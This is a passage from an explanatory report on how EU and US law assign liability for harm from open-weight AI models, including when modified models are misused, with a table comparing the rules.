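Another approach is to reward publishers for accepting such checks. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes offering companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. In comments to NTIA, Public Knowledge (2024) discussed a safe harbour based on certification and testing specifically for open models. With a safe harbour, a publisher could find out whether it was protected from liability while it could still change the model. But a model could pass today's tests and become much more harmful when somebody invents a better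 way to fine-tune it.

### The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to update their laws. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only about a third of member states had published draft bills. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company.

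The European Union's Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault. It covers psychological harm (Covington, 2025). Under the Directive, software "is a product for the purposes of applying no-fault liability", and a provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is therefore wrong to suggest that Europe's rules leave out AI systems.

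Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) describes the exception for free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". A university that posts a model for research should qualify. A company that charges for the model doesn't, and one that gives it away to sell hosting can't be sure it qualifies. Many open-weight models may also not count as open-source, because their licences forbid certain uses or their publishers keep the training code secret.

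Under the Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, also becomes a manufacturer. This should make a medical supplier responsible for a model it has fine-tuned. But the Directive's definition of control includes modifications that the original manufacturer "authorises or consents to". A victim could argue that an open licence authorises every modification in advance. The publisher would answer that general permission isn't control over a particular change. That seems the better reading, but the wording is open to dispute.

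If a business builds a non-commercial open-source model into its own product, the business can be liable for the model's defects while the model's publisher is not. According to Reed Smith, failing to provide security updates can make a product defective, and companies can't exclude their liability by contract. A commercial publisher therefore can't rely on a licence that disclaims all responsibility.

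The Directive would help the victims of the hospital attack less. The hospital couldn't claim, because only individuals can. The patient would have to show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. The Directive's introductory text counts some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, as reasonably foreseeable use, but a deliberate cyberattack is very different.

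The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law. Members of the European Parliament were divided over it by late October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison fits a model that malfunctions better than one that someone else deliberately misuses.

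### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates companies in advance and doesn't give victims a right to damages. It exempts publishers of free and open-source models from preparing certain technical documents for regulators and downstream developers. To qualify, a publisher must use a free and open-source licence that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model", in the wording that the European Commission quotes. The publisher must also make public the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

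The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Publishers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open.

The Commission treats a downstream developer as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. That developer's duties cover only the modification. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on a few hundred film stills will be far below the threshold, as will most people who remove a model's safeguards.

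EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for breaking the rules "intentionally or negligently", so it doesn't have to prove that the provider wanted anyone to be harmed.

### American statutes and bills

Hyperdimensional notes that attempts to make American software developers generally liable by statute have mostly failed. The main laws on the most powerful models, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, instead make developers disclose their precautions against severe misuse, as Ramakrishnan explains. S.B. 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

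S.B. 53 doesn't exempt open weights. It covers making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits an open release. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, so they don't apply to a hobbyist who releases a variant. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. But if a publisher ignored the safety plan it had published under the law, an injured person could use that as evidence of negligence.

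Another California law, A.B. 316, prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. In the hospital example, a publisher could still argue that the gang, rather than the AI system, caused the harm.

Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would let people sue AI developers for defective design and failure to warn. A business that deploys a system and substantially modifies it could be liable as a developer.

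The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 punishes people who knowingly publish intimate pictures, including realistic fakes, without consent. It also requires platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't make the publisher of an image model liable for supplying the model. California's A.B. 621 goes further by letting victims sue someone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the making or sharing of sexual deepfakes. A victim could therefore succeed against a company that consciously ignored a serious risk of misuse, even if the company never wanted it to happen. A court would still have to decide whether publishing a general image model amounts to aiding the person who misused it.

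| Rule | State of mind | Who is responsible | Modified models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement under *Grokster* and *Cox* | Purpose of promoting infringement | Distributor with that purpose | Publisher's liability uncertain |
| Negligence | No purpose required; failure to take reasonable care | Anyone who carelessly causes the harm | Publisher may be liable for foreseeable misuse |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None | Manufacturer | Commercial supplier of a substantially modified product becomes a manufacturer |
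| EU AI Act | Intent or negligence for fines | Provider of the model | Major modifier responsible for its own changes |
| S.B. 53 | None for the basic disclosure duties | Large developers of the most powerful models | Small modifiers outside the main duties |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | No purpose required | Developer, and sometimes deployer | Deployer that substantially modifies a system can be liable as a developer |
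| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Knowing publication | Person who publishes the picture | No special rule |
| A.B. 621 | Knowledge or recklessness for those who help | Maker or sharer of the picture, and those who help | No special rule |

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) observes that open models make it harder to divide responsibility among everyone involved. Treating a major modifier as a manufacturer or developer works well when the modifier is a medical supplier with insurance and a known address, but it doesn't help when a gang fine-tunes a model for its own attack and never supplies the result to anyone. In that case, the patient's most realistic claim against the publisher is negligence, which she can bring only if she finds out which model the gang used.
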